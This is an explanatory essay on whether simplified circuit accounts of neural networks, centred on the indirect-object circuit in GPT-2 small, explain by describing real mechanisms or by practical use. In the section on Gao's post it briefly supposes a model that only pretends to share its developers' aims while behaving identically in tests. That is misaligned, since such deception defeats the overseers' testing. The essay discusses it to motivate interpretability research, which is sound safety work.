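# Simplified circuit accounts of neural networks: fidelity to the weights and explanatory use

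## What a circuit account says and what it leaves out

A circuit account describes how a small part of an artificial neural network produces one of the network's behaviours. It identifies a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, and describes what each component does. Circuit accounts are a main product of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. They exist for image classifiers and language models, and each leaves out most of the network. Researchers disagree about why such a partial description should count as an explanation.

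### Networks as graphs

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. The first layer takes in numbers that represent the input, each later layer transforms what the previous one produced, and the last layer's numbers are the output. The weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. They stay the same for every input. An activation is an intermediate value the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations change from one input to the next.

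Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, change any of them, and run the calculation again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the field a "strange science" because researchers start with complete knowledge of the network at the lowest level but still don't understand it.

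Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, the final state h at a token's position is therefore a sum:

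h = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A₁₂ + M₁₂)

Here h₀ is the token's initial encoding, A₁ is what the heads of the first layer added, M₁ is what that layer's MLP added, and so on. The formula ignores a rescaling step. Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can ask what any one term contributed. The sum also suggests a graph of the network, with components as nodes and the routes by which one component's output reaches another as edges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this graph.

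Each attention head has two groups of weights. One determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, or "attends to", and the other determines what the head writes into the residual stream when it attends to them.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tries to explain how GPT-2 small correctly completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The network gives every possible next token a score, and the paper measures success by the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

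A researcher who suspects that four particular heads in the middle of the network matter for this can test the idea by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Zero is a crude choice because later components may rely on the head's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Peter went to the store, Luke gave a drink to"). Such an average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name occurs twice. In a stripped-down network containing only the heads they kept, replacing these four heads' activations with their averages lowers the score difference between Mary and John from about 3.1 to 0.24, which is nearly a tie.

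An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, can test what the four heads contribute. It gives a component the activation it would have had on a different input. Here, it records the four heads' outputs on a second sentence in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer is "John". It then substitutes those outputs into a run on the original sentence, while every other component receives the original text. Across many such sentence pairs, the average score difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network now favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. The heads evidently carry information about who is giving, and the rest of the network uses it.

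### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a version of this swap that changes only one route through the graph at a time. They looked for the heads that most affect the final scores, then for the heads that most affect those heads, and so on. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Job, in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
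| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred already, and pass on where |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route, with the help of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", the subject (S) |
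| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

In outline, the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Further swaps showed that the S-Inhibition Heads, the four heads from the experiment above, send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues approximated the score difference by 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, where each variable is 1 if its signal is the original one and −1 if it is reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal score difference. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal, which one would not guess from the outline.

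The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the network's 144. Wang and colleagues give a figure of 1.1% because they count a head separately at each word position and keep most heads at only one or two positions. When they ablated all the other heads, the score difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. This faithfulness score depends on the ablation method.

The Backup Name Mover Heads complicate this account. To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, which on their account should have removed the last step. The score difference dropped by only 5%, because heads that had contributed little before were now doing the copying. Wang and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them.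 They kept the eight strongest of these heads, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Ablating a component can therefore do more than remove its contribution, because other components may change theirs in response. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that a researcher who has found one real causal pathway often cannot tell whether it is sufficient or is one of several that together produce the behaviour.

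Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the whole network behave differently. For some sets the gap reached 3.09, almost all of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still use the example. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model as its test case, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) observes that most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

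### Two simplifications

Researchers simplify GPT-2 small in two steps to get the recipe. They first drop components, then describe in words what each remaining one does. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise divides the field's work into finding the circuit and interpreting it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the two steps decomposition and description, and add validation as a third.

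Researchers must choose what counts as a component before they can decide which components to leave out. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads, which are easy to find because the network's designers defined them. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that networks divide naturally into such parts, since a single head, like a single neuron, often responds to several unrelated things.

A circuit account can leave out a component because ablating it was shown to matter little, or it can leave the component running without describing it. The MLPs are left out in the second sense. Wang and colleagues never ablated them when testing the circuit and gave them no role in the account. Ablating every MLP after the first layer lowers the average score difference to −1.1, so the network favours the wrong name. The 87% therefore comes from the 26 heads together with all of the MLPs running as usual, but the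 recipe describes only the heads.

The second simplification is in how the heads are named and described. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand, and such translations lose detail. The Name Mover Heads are described as attending to "Mary" and copying it, but on average only 0.59 of their attention goes to the right name. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads behave differently from one another despite their shared label: four resemble the regular Name Mover Heads, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. The Induction Heads got their name from earlier work, where they continued a repeated pattern by predicting what followed it last time. In this circuit, other heads use their output as a pointer to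 a position, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

The 87% is evidence only for the first simplification. It comes from running some heads and ablating others, so it would be the same even if Wang and colleagues had described every head's job wrongly. Those descriptions need separate evidence, and there is no agreed standard for judging them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and refers readers to causal abstraction, a proposal under which a simpler algorithm describes a network if interventions on one have matching effects on the other.

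### Faithful to what?

Fidelity is how accurately an account describes the network. An account can be accurate about one aspect of a network and wrong about another. For circuits, the aspects that matter are the outputs, the intermediate steps under intervention, and the weights.

An account is faithful to the outputs if it gives the same answers as the network, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. This is a weak test because different accounts can give the same answers. For example, two rules for the task, "give the name that occurs only once" and "give the name other than the last one mentioned", agree on every sentence that Wang and colleagues used to find their circuit, so scores on those sentences can't be used to tell them apart. Different circuits can also get similar scores. A smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads came within 0.1 of the full network's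 score difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46.

Other sentences can separate the two rules. Wang and colleagues inserted remarks such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, so that both names occurred twice. The rule about the last name mentioned would still give the right answer, but a network that works by detecting repetition should make more errors. GPT-2 small put John ahead of Mary in 23% of these sentences, against 0.7% of the ordinary ones. Mentioning John again instead of Mary did not hurt performance. This is decent evidence for duplicate detection, but it also shows that the recipe is incomplete. Taken literally, the recipe would eliminate both names and leave nothing to output, yet the network still favoured the right name more than three quarters of the time. Wang and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand how the network handles these sentences,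 and that someone could have thought of them without knowing the circuit.

Fidelity to the intermediate steps is a stricter standard. Explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, requires the activations an explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the network's own. Interventions are stricter still, because when a researcher changes the value at one step, the later steps should change as the account predicts. The account does well on one such test, the swap of the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs. The Name Mover Heads attended to the wrong name and copied it, as they should if they copy whichever name the S-Inhibition Heads don't steer them away from.

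All of that evidence comes from activations, which exist only for inputs that somebody has run. The weights are the same for every input, so working out a head's function from them would reveal something about how it treats sentences that nobody has tried. Wang and colleagues ran a check close to this on the Name Mover Heads. They took the network's early encoding of a name, multiplied it by the weights that determine what the head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest scores. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads, they examined behaviour on random sequences of tokens but skipped the weight analysis for lack of time. The circuit account includes both "copies names" and "detects duplicates", but only the first has this support from the weights.

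### The puzzle

If fidelity were all that mattered, circuits would be unnecessary, because every output of a network already has a perfectly faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation". It is the complete trace of the computation, listing in order every multiplication and addition that leads from the input to the output. They point out that this trace is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

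A line-by-line trace of the network's computation is close to useless as an explanation. A reader could check every line of the trace for the sentence about Mary and John without learning that the repetition of "John" affected the answer. The trace for a sentence about Anna and Peter would have different numbers throughout, and neither trace would indicate that the network had solved both in the same way. The traces contain this information, but the reader would still have to find it.

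A readable story has the opposite problem, because it may be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to their first paper, describe two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. They add that other plausible explanations have turned out to be "complete confabulations" that correspond to nothing inside the model. Such a story can leave readers feeling that they understand the network when they do not, partly because it is easy to follow.

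Every circuit account falls between the trace and the confabulation. The indirect-object circuit is readable and partly wrong, or at least simplified in places, and people still learn from it. There are three main positions on why such an account explains, when it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it explains by describing, at least approximately, the real mechanism that produces the network's behaviour. A second position is that it explains through what people can do with it, which is close to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms for prediction and other practical goals. The third is that a circuit account is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that scientists keep because it helps a model explain. On this view, the account can be wrong in detail and still explain, as long as the network itself constrains how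 the account is simplified.

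## The case that a circuit explains by describing the real mechanism

The view that a circuit account explains by describing a network's real mechanism comes from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. Philosophers called the new mechanists hold that scientists in those fields explain a phenomenon by finding its mechanism, meaning the parts that produce it, what each part does, and how the parts are organised. A circuit account has the same form, with attention heads or neurons as the parts.

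### Predicting and explaining

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, starts with models that predict a system's behavior without explaining it, because they produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the system's own. Ptolemy's astronomy predicts where the planets will appear, but nobody now thinks that its system of circles explains why they move. A machine built from Tinkertoys can play tic-tac-toe, but its blueprint doesn't explain how humans play. You can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

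Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, and "how-actually" if it describes the ones that do. He counts only how-actually models as adequate explanations. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a requirement that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. On their view, a model that doesn't meet this requirement only redescribes the phenomenon.

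A programmer could write the recipe for the Mary-and-John task in a few lines of code that would do the task well, but the program would be at best a how-possibly model of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues claimed more, because they assigned the steps to particular heads and then intervened on those heads. When they swapped the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs, the Name Mover Heads copied the wrong name, so at least one dependency in the recipe corresponds to a causal relation in the network. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, such correspondences make the account explanatory.

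Craver admits that his examples can't settle the matter, since someone could insist that Ptolemy's models do explain. He argues mainly on practical grounds that a model of the mechanism lets people answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and so gives them more control. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube without dropping it into a trap. Three of seven learned to insert the stick from the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing this even after Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless. On Craver's reading, they had learned a regularity without understanding the causes behind it.

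This defence brings Craver closer to the view that explanations are valuable for what people can do with them. The two views still differ, because Craver holds that an account that gets the mechanism wrong doesn't explain, even if it is a good tool for prediction.

### Treating a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Most methods for explaining AI answer narrow questions, such as which features of an input influenced one decision. Kästner and Crook think that no number of such answers would explain how the whole system works, which people need to understand to anticipate its behaviour in new situations.

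They recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler functions, localization assigns each function to a part of the system, and recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they responded to. The team then traced the connections into neurons that seemed to detect curves. In this circuit of about 50,000 weights, early neurons responded to simple edge-like patterns, later ones combined these into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combined those.

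To check whether the neurons detected curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers used artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. They also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and its curve detectors responded much like the originals. Similar responses alone would not show that the two networks work alike, just as a Tinkertoy machine that plays tic-tac-toe doesn't show how people play it. The comparison is stronger evidence here because the researchers had worked out the algorithm from InceptionV1's own weights.

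Kästner and Crook argue for practical value using the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple could make CLIP classify it as a phone, an error that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. These neurons help explain why CLIP relied on the label, which highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not do. Anyone who knew about the neurons could predict that other labels would cause similar errors.

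Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses the same strategies and also discusses language models. He thinks these strategies can reveal components that researchers would miss if they applied separate explanation methods without a common plan. He is more cautious than Kästner and Crook about scale. The curve circuit takes up only the early part of a 22-layer network, and success on small parts or small models does not guarantee that researchers can decompose a large one.

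### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi support the realist view with the more ambitious claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it did not see in training. A network that generalises has learned regularities, and these give it internal structure. They say something has structure when a short description can replace a long list of observations. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce an endless table of a pendulum's positions. The learned structure determines how the network gets from input to output, so they regard it as an implicit explanation of the output. They call the idealised form of this explanation, for a given set of inputs, the "ur-explanation".

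If there is an ur-explanation, a researcher's explanation can match it well or badly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore consider explanatory faithfulness, their layer-by-layer comparison of activations, well defined. Someone who treats the network as a black box can compare only outputs.

The definition can't be a complete standard for good explanations, because the full trace of the computation would meet it perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and want explanations to be compressed and understandable as well as faithful. They grant that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. They are realists about whether an explanation is true of the network, but allow human interests to help decide which truths it includes.

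They also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability:

- **Model-level:** it explains the neural network itself, and not the larger software system that may add prompts, tools or several networks working together.
- **Ontic:** it refers to real entities. An explanation on which the aether pushed a pen off a desk describes a chain of causes, but it is not ontic if there is no aether.
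- **Causal-mechanistic:** it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to real atoms but gives no such chain.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible observation would count against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define this term separately, so this is its usual meaning in the philosophy of science.

The ontic condition excludes explanations that rely on idealizations with no counterpart in the network. Craver defends a similar condition for science in general in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, arguing that the structure of scientists' representations can't settle the central questions about explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that their definition only defines a field, and that research outside it can be just as valuable, so the definition can't be used to show that idealized accounts fail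 to explain.

The indirect-object account does well on three of the conditions. It concerns the network alone, it refers to heads that exist, and Wang and colleagues ran tests it could have failed. It falls short on the causal-mechanistic condition because it gives the MLPs no role and doesn't explain how later heads use the Induction Heads' output. A strict reading of that condition would therefore exclude the account, even though it is one of the field's best-known results.

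### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi still have to show that the entities in a circuit account are real, and that a researcher's explanation matches the ur-explanation, which nobody can observe directly. To show both, they adapt the no-miracles argument, a defence of scientific realism associated with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The argument is that scientific theories accurately predict things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. The theories are therefore probably approximately true, and the unseen things they describe, such as electrons, are probably real.

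Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument first to the networks. A neural network is a bit like a theory because it condenses data and predicts new cases. Its success would be miraculous if nothing inside it corresponded to anything in the world. They conclude that successful networks contain genuine representations.

According to the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, for activations to represent something, they must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent it. The ablation and swap experiments suggest that the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs meet all three conditions.

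Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are representations in Harding's sense, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be badly wrong. The explanation therefore probably approximates the ur-explanation.

The weakest premise is that badly wrong explanations would rarely pass the tests. That depends on how strict the tests are and how many wrong explanations there are. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate explanations are roughly right and all 10 pass. If 30 of the 90 wrong ones also pass, an explanation that passes has a 25% chance of being right. If one of the 90 passes, the chance is 91%. Calling the success of a wrong explanation a miracle assumes something like the second case, but nobody knows how often wrong circuit accounts pass the usual tests.

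Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this. They say the statistical tests used in practice may be much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness, and that some published explanations do noticeable damage when researchers substitute them for the computation they describe. Their example of a success is an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The no-miracles argument doesn't establish their further claim that the ur-explanation is unique. A network's success may show that it has learned something true about the world without showing that there is only one correct description of how it uses what it has learned.

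Even a unique ur-explanation might be beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in how neural networks behave. They offer no argument for it, though they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if it is false. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect networks to be too alien for people to understand, since scientists often invent new concepts when the old ones don't fit.

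### Understanding unfamiliar cases

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives a practical reason for wanting the real mechanism. He defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work against colleagues who prefer more modest goals with quicker benefits.

He argues that different hypotheses about a network can predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to might act identically in every test. He compares behavioural testing to looking for a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives scattered and sometimes misleading clues. A debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

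Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. Knowing why a safety method works gives developers some idea of which changes might break it. If they know only that it has worked so far, they may get no warning. The chimpanzees had the same problem, since a rule learned without its reasons may stop applying when the situation changes.

Gao doesn't claim the field is close to this goal. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. He describes the indirect-object circuit as very complex for such a simple behaviour. He is more hopeful about new networks trained to have few connections, in which his team found much smaller circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity.

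A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of the answer to even one question about a network would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong. The commenter mentions self-repair as a reason to doubt that even strong but imperfect assurance is practical. In self-repair, other components compensate for a damaged one, as the Backup Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small.

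This objection counts against claims of certainty more than against Gao's main point. Programmers prefer a debugger to guessing even though it doesn't prove that a program is free of faults. Another difficulty is that Gao values explanations for what they reveal about unfamiliar cases, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs. An explanation could match every activation on those inputs and still be wrong out of distribution, where Gao most needs it to be right. To support his argument, realists need evidence, for example from the weights, that the mechanism stays the same on other inputs.

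### What circuits leave out

Realists hold that a circuit account explains by being true. Every published account omits something, which seems to be a problem for this view, but realists can reply that an incomplete account can still be true, just as a map without footpaths can still show the roads correctly.

Craver places models on a scale that runs from a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, to an ideally complete description, which includes everything relevant. He thinks that few if any models are complete, and that a complete one would contain too much detail for people to learn from or use. How much detail an explanation needs depends on the question, but once the question is set, he considers it an objective fact which details are relevant. Kästner and Crook similarly say that researchers don't need to explain a network "all the way down" to its individual weights, because patterns can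 involve many weights and recur throughout the network.

A neural network is a mathematical specification, and the computer that runs it usually has no physical part for each neuron. Stricter mechanists object that a complete mechanistic explanation would include the hardware. Rabiza replies that accounts of networks can be mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out the hardware, since it rarely affects why an algorithm succeeded or failed.

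The same defence is harder to apply to the MLPs in GPT-2 small. Realists could call them background conditions, like the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. Perhaps the MLPs keep the network working but don't help determine whether it gives Mary or John the higher probability. Ablating every MLP after the first makes John the more probable name, but we would expect this result whether the MLPs are background conditions or help select the name. By Craver's own standard, researchers can leave the MLPs out only if the MLPs are irrelevant to why the network predicts Mary over John, and researchers have to show that this is so.

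Craver also warns about filler terms, such as "encode", "inhibit" and "process", which can name an activity without saying how it happens. He accepts them as placeholders for future work, but thinks they create an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are provisional. The label "S-Inhibition Heads" partly avoids this criticism because Wang and colleagues showed what those heads do to the Name Mover Heads' attention. The claim that the Induction Heads supply a pointer is closer to a filler, since nobody has explained how the pointer works.

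None of this helps where an account is false, as the recipe is for sentences in which both names occur twice. A realist could say that the recipe is approximately true. Povich (2017), in *Model and World*, defends a version of realism that allows this. On this view, a model explains when it gives at least approximately true information about what the phenomenon depends on. Realists must then say how close to the truth an account has to be, and for which inputs.

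### Which parts are the real ones?

A mechanism has parts, but a neural network can be divided into parts in more than one way. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls the new mechanists' framework plausible but incomplete because it needs further constraints on what counts as an explanation. A constraint on how to choose parts would be especially useful for neural networks.

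Wang and colleagues used attention heads as their parts. Rabiza describes work at Anthropic that looked for parts in a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Individual neurons were hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the layer's activations as combinations of patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. It produced more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the researchers chose how many features to look for, and a larger number gave a finer picture of the model, so they seem to have chosen the parts as well as discovered them.

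Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this influence. They point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that the network's concepts take a particular mathematical form. They also endorse a saying by the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that people must also choose how to measure precision. These points are hard to reconcile with their claim that the ur-explanation is unique, unless they mean it is unique once someone has made these choices.

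The best realist reply is that mechanisms have levels. A biologist can describe a heart as chambers and valves or as muscle cells, and both descriptions can be true because cells make up the chambers. Rabiza likewise treats networks as nested mechanisms, with different levels suited to different readers. Researchers may choose the level, but their description of it can still be wrong. If they group neurons badly, interventions on the groups should not have the predicted effects. Kästner and Crook ask for several independent kinds of evidence so that a pattern is less likely to be a product of one method.

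This reply works when the different descriptions fit together, as descriptions of cells and chambers do, but not when two accounts at the same level contradict each other and both pass every available test. Realists could still insist that at most one is right, but they would have no evidence as to which.

Some networks may have no useful division into parts. Rabiza notes that complex networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on its interactions with many others. A researcher could still name the components of such a network, but no short description of what each one does would stay accurate for long. For these cases, Rabiza suggests explanations based on the overall pattern of connections.

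## The case that a circuit explains by what people can do with it

Realists about circuits already accept that people's interests affect what counts as a good explanation. Craver thinks the question being asked determines how much detail an explanation needs, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the best explanation depends partly on the reader's concepts and purposes. Pragmatists go further and say that an account explains because of what it does for the people who have it.

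The idea that a circuit explains by what people can do with it covers at least three claims. People often confuse them, but you can accept any one without accepting the others. The first is that an explanation answers a question that a particular person asked. The second is that an explanation gives its intended users understanding, which they show through their skill in using it. The third is that an account is justified by helping people succeed at practical tasks, such as making an AI system safer.

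### Explanations as answers

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He compares the word "explanation" to "son". Every son is a man, but being a son is not the same as being a man. Likewise, an explanation may consist of true statements, but they are an explanation because they answer somebody's question.

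In van Fraassen's formal theory, as Lloyd and Anderson (1993) describe it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, a why-question has three parts:

- **The topic, P:** the fact that the person is asking about.
- **The contrast class, X:** a set of possibilities that includes P and the alternatives to it that the person has in mind.
- **The relevance relation, R:** the kind of connection that a statement must have to P and X to count as an answer.

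The full question is then "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X, given R?" It arises only if the background knowledge in that context implies that P is true and the alternatives are false, and leaves open at least one possible answer of the kind R requires.

People rarely state the contrast class, but it affects what they want to know. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* gives the example "Why did Adam, rather than Satan, eat the apple?" A good answer has to mention a difference between Adam and Satan. If the question were why Adam ate the apple rather than a fig, a good answer would probably mention a difference between the fruits.

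Van Fraassen's use of the relevance relation is more controversial. He uses it to solve an old puzzle about towers and shadows. A tower's height seems to explain the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length doesn't seem to explain the tower's height, even though the same trigonometry lets you calculate either from the other.

Van Fraassen responds with a story in which a guest asks his host why a tower on the estate must have such a long shadow. The host replies that he built the tower in 1930, when Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old, and made it 175 feet high in her honour. The height determines the length of the shadow. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host had killed a maid he loved, and had vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. If she is right, the tower is so high because the shadow had to reach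 the terrace, and van Fraassen holds that in this context the shadow explains the height. One could object that the vow, rather than the shadow, explains the height, but the story still shows that two people can want different kinds of reasons.

### Two questions about one sentence

Suppose someone sees GPT-2 small complete the sentence about the store with "Mary" and asks why it predicted "Mary" rather than "John". Both names are in the sentence and the Name Mover Heads can copy either, so they need the part of the circuit account that describes how the S-Inhibition Heads make the Name Mover Heads attend less to the repeated name, "John".

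The other person asks why the network chose "Mary" rather than "Anna", a name that isn't in the sentence. The repetition of "John" doesn't answer this, because it only counts against "John". This person needs to know that the Name Mover Heads attend to names in the text and copy them. They may also need to know about components that Wang and colleagues never looked for.

Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the network's scores for "Mary" and "John", so a component that raises both scores equally has no effect on their measurement. The circuit could omit such a component without getting a lower faithfulness score, even though the component could matter a great deal to why the network prefers "Mary" to "Anna". To explain that preference, researchers would have to search again using the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "Anna", and they might find a different circuit.

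The relevance relation can differ too. Two people might both ask why GPT-2 small has Backup Name Mover Heads, but one wants to know what inside the network makes these heads start copying, and the other wants to know what in training produced them. Wang and colleagues' guess about dropout answers only the question about training.

Realists can accept all of this, since the answers about Mary, John and Anna can all be true of the same network. Van Fraassen's theory gives a good reason why a circuit account can leave out so much, since most of the network may be irrelevant to the question. But it doesn't follow that an answer can be useful instead of true.

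### Can anything explain anything?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory would let almost anything explain almost anything, because it puts no limits on the relevance relation. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and the relevance relation is astrological influence. Under van Fraassen's theory, a true description of where the stars and planets were could then count as an explanation, but Kitcher and Salmon think we should reject the question.

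Lloyd and Anderson, drawing on work by Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen would reject it too. He limits relevance in two stages. Accepted science determines which factors are scientifically relevant, and the context then determines which of these matter to the person asking. He writes that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", so astrology fails at the first stage. Kitcher and Salmon quote part of this passage, but Lloyd and Anderson say they apply it only to judging answers and overlook that it also lets van Fraassen reject questions.

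Kitcher and Salmon also argue that limits would conflict with van Fraassen's empiricism, because he could avoid "anything goes" only by admitting that theories have some objective virtue besides fitting what people observe. Lloyd and Anderson don't think he has to admit this, because people can find out which relations are objective only by relying on their best theories. Kitcher and Salmon themselves appeal to twentieth-century science when they reject astrology. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that realists and anti-realists can describe equally well how scientists explain things, so neither side can use a theory of explanation to refute the other.

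This defence of van Fraassen seems right for physics or astronomy but is less helpful for neural networks. It relies on an accepted science to determine what is relevant, and interpretability researchers don't yet agree on what a mechanistic description is. Someone who finds a circuit account illuminating therefore has no established theory of networks to check whether it refers to the right sort of thing.

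Experiments can partly make up for this. Suppose someone explains the answer "Mary" by saying that "Mary" comes after "John" in the alphabet. This is true, and it would count as an answer under a strange enough relevance relation. But when Mary does the giving, the network switches to "John", though the alphabetical order hasn't changed. A pragmatist can require every answer to pass tests like this one. That solves the problem of the stars, but it makes the right answer to a person's chosen question depend on the network, which brings back much of Kaplan and Craver's requirement that the dependencies in a model correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

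### Understanding as a skill

Explainable AI is the broad field that tries to make AI systems and their decisions understandable. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Andrés Páez (2019) starts from the people who use an explanation. Páez argues that researchers in the field can't tell whether an explanation has succeeded until they say what it means to understand a system.

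Páez gives the example of a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Páez concludes that the man doesn't understand global warming. Following the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, he treats the ability to think through such hypothetical cases as a sign of understanding. Whether an account gives understanding therefore depends on what people can work out with it.

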